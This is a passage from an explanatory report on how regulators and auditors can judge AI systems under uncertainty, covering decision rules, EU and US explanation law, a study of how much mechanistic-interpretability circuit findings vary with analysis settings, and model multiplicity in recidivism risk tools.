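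The last row of the table gives the lowest maximum regret possible without more evidence. If the regulator approves with probability t, the expected regret is 100t under the harmful explanation and 20(1 − t) under the harmless one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at t = 20/120 = 1/6. Gupta derives the general formula and warns that it is a theoretical result, not a recommendation to leave high-stakes decisions to chance. Manski shows that a health planner can achieve a similar result without chance by giving different treatments to different shares of the patients. A partial release of an AI system would work the same way only if the harm were proportional to the number of users.

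Manski favours minimax regret because it accounts for both the probability of an error and the size of the resulting loss. But the result can depend on a single extreme possibility. If the regulator added an explanation under which withholding approval would cause a loss of 500, the minimax-regret choice would switch to approval, however far-fetched that explanation was. The set must therefore contain only credible explanations. It might also omit the true explanation because nobody has thought of it. Manski accepts that decision theory doesn't address this problem.

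### Priors and the value of a test

The Bayesian rule is less sensitive to far-fetched explanations because it can give them low probabilities, but a regulator has to choose those probabilities before reading the records. Records that fit both explanations equally well leave p unchanged, so two regulators who start with p at 5% and 50% will reach opposite decisions from the same records.

A test for which the explanations predict different results could show which one is correct. The table shows how much a Bayesian should value a perfect test, and one that gives the right answer 90% of the time under either explanation.

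| Probability that the harmful explanation is true | Choice without a test | Expected cost | Value of a perfect test | Value of a 90% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Approve | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 1/6 | Either | 16.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 50% | Withhold | 10 | 10 | 4 |

For example, if the system has a 50% chance of being harmful, a regulator without a test would withhold it, at an expected loss of 10. A regulator who follows the 90% accurate test would approve a harmful system 5% of the time and withhold a harmless one 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 6. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 4. It also helps a regulator who refuses to choose a prior, because following it reduces the maximum regret from 20 to 10.

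Recording a different kind of evidence can also help. In Gupta's experiment, two language models made 4,800 choices for simulated customers. The choices didn't settle which of two product investments the customers would value more in any of 36 comparisons, partly because the samples were small. Adding the models' reports of each customer's strongest preference settled three of nine comparisons for each model. A simple program that read the preference directly from the instructions settled seven of nine.

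### When two worlds leave the same record

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, published in October 2026, put a limit on what any decision rule can achieve without such a test. Consider a safe world and a harmful world that produce the same record before an AI system is deployed. A rule that sees only this record must behave identically in both worlds. Suppose it approves with probability a, withholds with probability w and abstains with probability r. It is wrong with probability a in the harmful world and w in the safe one. Since a + w = 1 − r, at least one of these error rates must be

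at least (1 − r)/2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore errs at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. The proof doesn't depend on how sophisticated the rule is or how much computing power it uses.

The bound weights both kinds of error equally, so it can't determine which rule to use. Approving with probability 1/6 is wrong five times out of six in the safe world, but it has the lowest maximum regret in the earlier example because those errors do little harm. If the system stays out of use until someone decides, abstaining in the safe world forgoes the same benefits as withholding.

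To illustrate the bound, Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each with one safe and one harmful deployment whose records were identical. Because the records were identical, each of nine decision rules gave the same answer for both deployments in every pair. The pairs are artificial, so they don't show how often real audits face this problem.

Behera and Payal then used a monitor to track new outcomes after deployment. It approved a system only if the upper bound on the rate of harm was acceptable for every group of users. With up to 20,000 observations per deployment, it met their standard for telling safe from harmful in all 272 pairs. In harder tests, they varied how far the rate of harm was from a 15% threshold, how rare the affected group was, and how many outcomes were missing. The monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only 4 of 18 settings. It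 also relies on rates of harm staying stable and missing outcomes being unrelated to harm, and it cannot detect by itself when these assumptions fail.

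## How should auditors treat an explanation submitted as evidence?

A decision rule can only be as good as the record it uses, and the company seeking approval often writes much of that record, including the account of how its system works. An auditor needs to know whether that account is true and whether another competent analyst would have written a different one.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation is meant to let authorities assess whether a system complies with the Act. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs.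 The list doesn't mention circuits or features. The "general logic" comes under design specifications, so a provider could arguably satisfy this item by describing what it built and what the system optimises.

People have a separate right to an explanation if they believe that a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

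*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the documentation rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

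In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the official commentary accepts more than one way of selecting them from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

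| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Credit history | 25 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 77 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 10 points on income when compared with applicants who just passed, and 20 points on credit history when compared with all applicants. A lender that reported only the largest shortfall could therefore truthfully give either reason.

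These rules require an accurate explanation, though none explicitly requires a unique one. Several explanations can be accurate if they are compatible, like the two shortfalls. But a provider that can't rule out an incompatible explanation of its system doesn't know whether its own is true. A duty to be accurate therefore makes identifiability important whenever a provider makes a claim about mechanisms.

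In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks for EU guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and actionable, not only accurate. An actionable explanation shows people what they could change to get a different result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many attribution methods cannot reliably identify such changes.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

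In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits could support statements in technical documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would submit the same statement if they used the same tool on the same model but with different reasonable settings. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification (IOI).

Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

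- what the search optimises;
- how it cuts an edge;
- which altered prompts supply the replacement signal, if the method needs one;
- how to score a circuit;
- what threshold the score must reach;
- which version of the prompts to use;
- which sample of prompts to draw.

Each complete set of choices is a *specification*. The plan, which Mahale registered before the main run, contained 18,480 of them. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software. Mahale left the software as it was, since it was part of what the study was testing. This left six objectives, 22 combinations of cutting method and replacement prompts, four scores, three thresholds, two prompt versions and five samples:

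6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840.

In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the threshold, so 7,561 specifications produced a claim.

A fixed program translated each circuit into a statement for the people overseeing the system. The main version recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether its size was "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed". Mahale did not use a language model for this step because its variability would have affected the results.

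The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications drawn at random, without replacement, give different statements. If n_c of N specifications give statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

Suppose ten analyses split 4, 3 and 3 among three statements. The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 24/90 = 0.733. The *top share*, the fraction of analyses that give the most common statement, is 0.4.

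Mahale's filing criterion uses the top share. With a tolerance of α, a statement is fit to file if

top share ≥ 1 − α.

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require at least 95%, 90% and 80% of analyses to give the same statement. A statement can pass even when many pairs of analyses disagree. If eight of ten analyses give one statement and two give another, the first statement passes at the 20% tolerance, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs, or 36%, disagree.

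The real results were close to those of the 4–3–3 example. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, that the behaviour came from early layers and a distributed circuit, had a share of 41.1%, so it failed at every tolerance. The second most common, that the behaviour came from late layers and a sparse circuit, had 28.5%. Mahale also tried simpler statements for people affected by a decision, based on which part of the input mattered. Even with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs differed.

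### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size?

Mahale recalculated the flip rate after restricting comparisons to specifications that shared a setting or produced circuits of the same size.

| What the compared specifications share | Pairs with different statements |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The method of cutting edges | 70.1% |
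| The score used to evaluate circuits | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement comes from circuit size, not from any single setting. Size isn't a setting in this study because it results from the threshold rule. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. All 2,692 specifications that gave 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the statement "early layers, distributed", and they account for most of its support. The statement "late layers, sparse" comes from small circuits. The two most common statements therefore contradict each other largely because one comes from very large circuits and the other from very small ones.

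Circuit size also affects the finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. A circuit with 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.2% with one that has at least 5,000, and nearly a quarter of all pairs combine circuits of these sizes.

A more basic problem is that the smallest circuits, those with 10 edges, got only about 51% of prompts right, when guessing would get 50%. These circuits produced a third of the claims, and they probably survived because of how Mahale selected circuits. More than half of the claims came from circuits scored by *comprehensiveness*, which normally measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, so it doesn't require the circuit to work by itself. An auditor could reject the smallest circuits as explanations without comparing them with any others. Mahale does not give a flip rate for accurate circuits alone, which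 would be more useful to an auditor.

The remaining disagreement of about 27% exceeds the 20% limit that Mahale set in advance. The very large circuits, which never disagreed, lower this average. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs gave different statements.

Mahale compared the circuits with random selections of edges to test whether the searches were better than chance. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The searches therefore find something about the model, but not enough to make the statements reliable. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits disagreed less often than the discovered ones, in 67.7% of pairs. But random circuits with 1,000 edges or more touch every component of the model, so they can only produce one statement.

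Mahale also checked whether the circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

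This counts against treating the circuits as interchangeable samples of one mechanism, the pattern that Bayat Makou and colleagues called phantom specialization. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits barely do the task. The more accurate ones make mistakes on different prompts, as their low kappa shows, but two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could do that too.

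The study covers one task in one small model. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m with 924 searches, including criteria for a failed replication, but had not run the searches when the study came out in August 2026. Results on a larger model could be better or worse, since it offers more ways for circuits to differ.

### Would agreement show that a claim is true?

A statement that passed Mahale's criterion could still be false. In the study, statements from the largest circuits agreed perfectly about where the behaviour was located, but so did statements from random circuits of the same sizes. The agreement came from how the program translated circuits into statements. Similarly, ten analysts using conditional Shapley values could all report that a model uses an input it ignores.

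Agreement among analysts is stronger evidence when they could have made different mistakes. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, and each analyst picks the right one 70% of the time. If ten analysts work independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If they all use the same tool and share its errors, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

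Disagreement among explanations can show that some are false, even when an auditor doesn't know which is true. If the nine statements in Mahale's study exclude one another, at most 41.1% of the specifications gave a true statement, so at least 58.9% gave a false one. The filing criterion is therefore more useful for rejecting evidence than for accepting it.

Explanations that seem to conflict may also turn out to be compatible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their results could not be compared because they had used different methods. An auditor who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

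### Matching the use to the claim

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions submit a *Validity Case*, which sets out the evidence for each claim that will affect a decision and limits how the institution may use that claim. In one example, an employer's model predicts how long employees will stay. Managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence, and the employer plans to reject low-scoring applicants automatically.

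The employer makes three claims. The first is that the model predicts how long people stay, which past records may support. The second is that leaving early shows a lack of diligence, although people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The third is that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment, which good predictions alone don't establish. Mukundan and colleagues would have the employer withdraw the second claim, including from the reasons it gives applicants, and delay automatic rejection until there is evidence for the third.

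An assessor can reach one of four findings, and each calls for a different response. The examples below return to the lending model 4x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the income reported by the applicant and x₂ is the income reported by the employer.

| Finding | Response | Example from lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "The model found the applicant untrustworthy" |
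| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | "The loan officers trusted the applicant's figure more", based only on records where the figures match |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | "The limit is five times income", for applicants whose figures match |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Stop relying on it and review past decisions | "The model ignores the employer's figure", when a query shows that it doesn't |

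Mukundan and colleagues don't require a unique explanation if every credible explanation would justify the same action. If credible explanations would justify different actions, the institution can't simply choose the most convenient one, and the assessor would need a rule such as minimax regret.

This approach suits circuits better than a single pass mark does. A claim such as "this circuit gives the right answer on 95% of these prompts" can be true whatever other analysts find, and may be enough for a limited purpose. "The model does this in its early layers" is a stronger claim, and a provider that wants to rely on it would have to address the analyses that point to late layers. Mahale's measurements could supply part of the evidence for a Validity Case, in which the assessor must otherwise judge how much support is enough. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested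 whether assessors would reach consistent conclusions.

### When good models disagree about a person

Even when an explanation describes the deployed model accurately, a person may reasonably complain that an equally good model might have treated them differently. Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend and return to prison within five years of release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, researchers built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and trained simple models that add up points for each risk factor. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

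Two models drawn at random agreed about 91% of the time, but about 30% of people received conflicting predictions from at least two of the 78 models. All the disagreement falls on that 30%, so two random models disagree about 30% of the time for someone in that group (0.09/0.30). Most of these people had scores close to the threshold between the two predictions.

The models often gave the same prediction for different reasons, since the points they assigned to each factor varied considerably. A person classified as high-risk by all 78 models could therefore receive a different list of main reasons from each. Under Article 86, the relevant reasons are those behind the actual decision, so a correct explanation of that decision remains correct even if the other 77 models give different reasons. But the differences would matter to someone who argued that the choice of model was arbitrary, or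 who wanted to know what causes reoffending.

The researchers propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This policy classifies someone as high-risk only if all the models do. The table compares it with RisCanvi and with the average of ten new models used one at a time.

| Method | Non-reoffenders classified as high-risk | Reoffenders missed | Balanced accuracy |
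| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| One new model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It is almost the same for the last two methods, but they misclassify different people. About 29% of the test group reoffended, so compared with one new model, the lowest-score policy would wrongly classify about 200 fewer people as high-risk and miss almost 80 more reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how society weighs the two errors.

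The policy also depends on how many models the institution collects. Suppose only 5% of good models would classify a particular person as low-risk. A random sample of five models has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 78 has a 98% chance. Adding models can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the institution would have to fix the collection in advance and justify it.

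Another option is to send uncertain cases to a human expert. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) give each case a score that combines how far the models' average prediction is from the threshold with how much each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to the expert.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with language models, on language tasks and on classifying records from tables. Checking several models instead of one let far fewer wrong predictions through without review and only moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts. A fairly small group of models gave almost the same results as a much larger one.

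Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree and still be wrong, and that such a case may never reach a human. A person's right to challenge a decision therefore shouldn't depend on whether the models disagreed about that person's case.

### What should accompany an explanation?

When several explanations fit equally well, an interested party can choose the one that suits it best. An auditor who sees only the chosen explanation can't tell whether it was the first result or the most convenient of a hundred. This is an argument for submitting the following along with the explanation:

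- the exact claim, the decision it is meant to support and the assumptions behind it;
- all the analyses that the company ran, including those that failed or gave no result, and any plan it registered beforehand;
- the share of analyses that support the claim, and the strongest evidence against it;
- the results of the same method on a random baseline;
- enough access to the system for the auditor to run other analyses.

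Mahale's protocol covers much of the second and third items. It requires the company to list every defensible setting with a citation, publish the program that turns results into statements, and report the top share, the flip rate and the share of analyses that produced nothing. It doesn't require the regulator to decide which settings are correct.

But the company still decides which settings to list. In the 4–3–3 example, a company that listed only the first four analyses could report a top share of 100%. Auditors can guard against this by adding settings of their own. The company could also make its claim so vague that every analysis supports it, in which case auditors can ask whether the vague claim is enough to justify the decision. If the claim is about what a model does with particular inputs, auditors can often test it by changing those inputs.

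Auditors need access to a system to check an explanation of it, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act provide that access in some cases. The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors. It can also fine companies that respond to its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A selective explanation might count as incomplete or misleading even if every sentence in it is true, although the amendments don't address this case.

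Auditors also need to know what other researchers have found. Lan and colleagues point out that criticisms, failed replications and small negative results often appear only in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. They propose a public platform where researchers can add such results to existing work at any time, and a system that traces each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Experts would gradually turn what is learned into guidelines for auditors. The first examples Lan and colleagues give of such guidelines include testing methods on random models, reporting unfavourable cases and following up correlations with interventions.

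Biology and medicine already have shared standards of this kind, such as those for reporting gene-activity experiments and grading clinical evidence. Lan and colleagues want interpretability guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision because researchers do not yet agree on good practice. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Mukundan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own proposal, which requires an independent assessor to examine whether the evidence supports the claim, even if the paperwork is complete.
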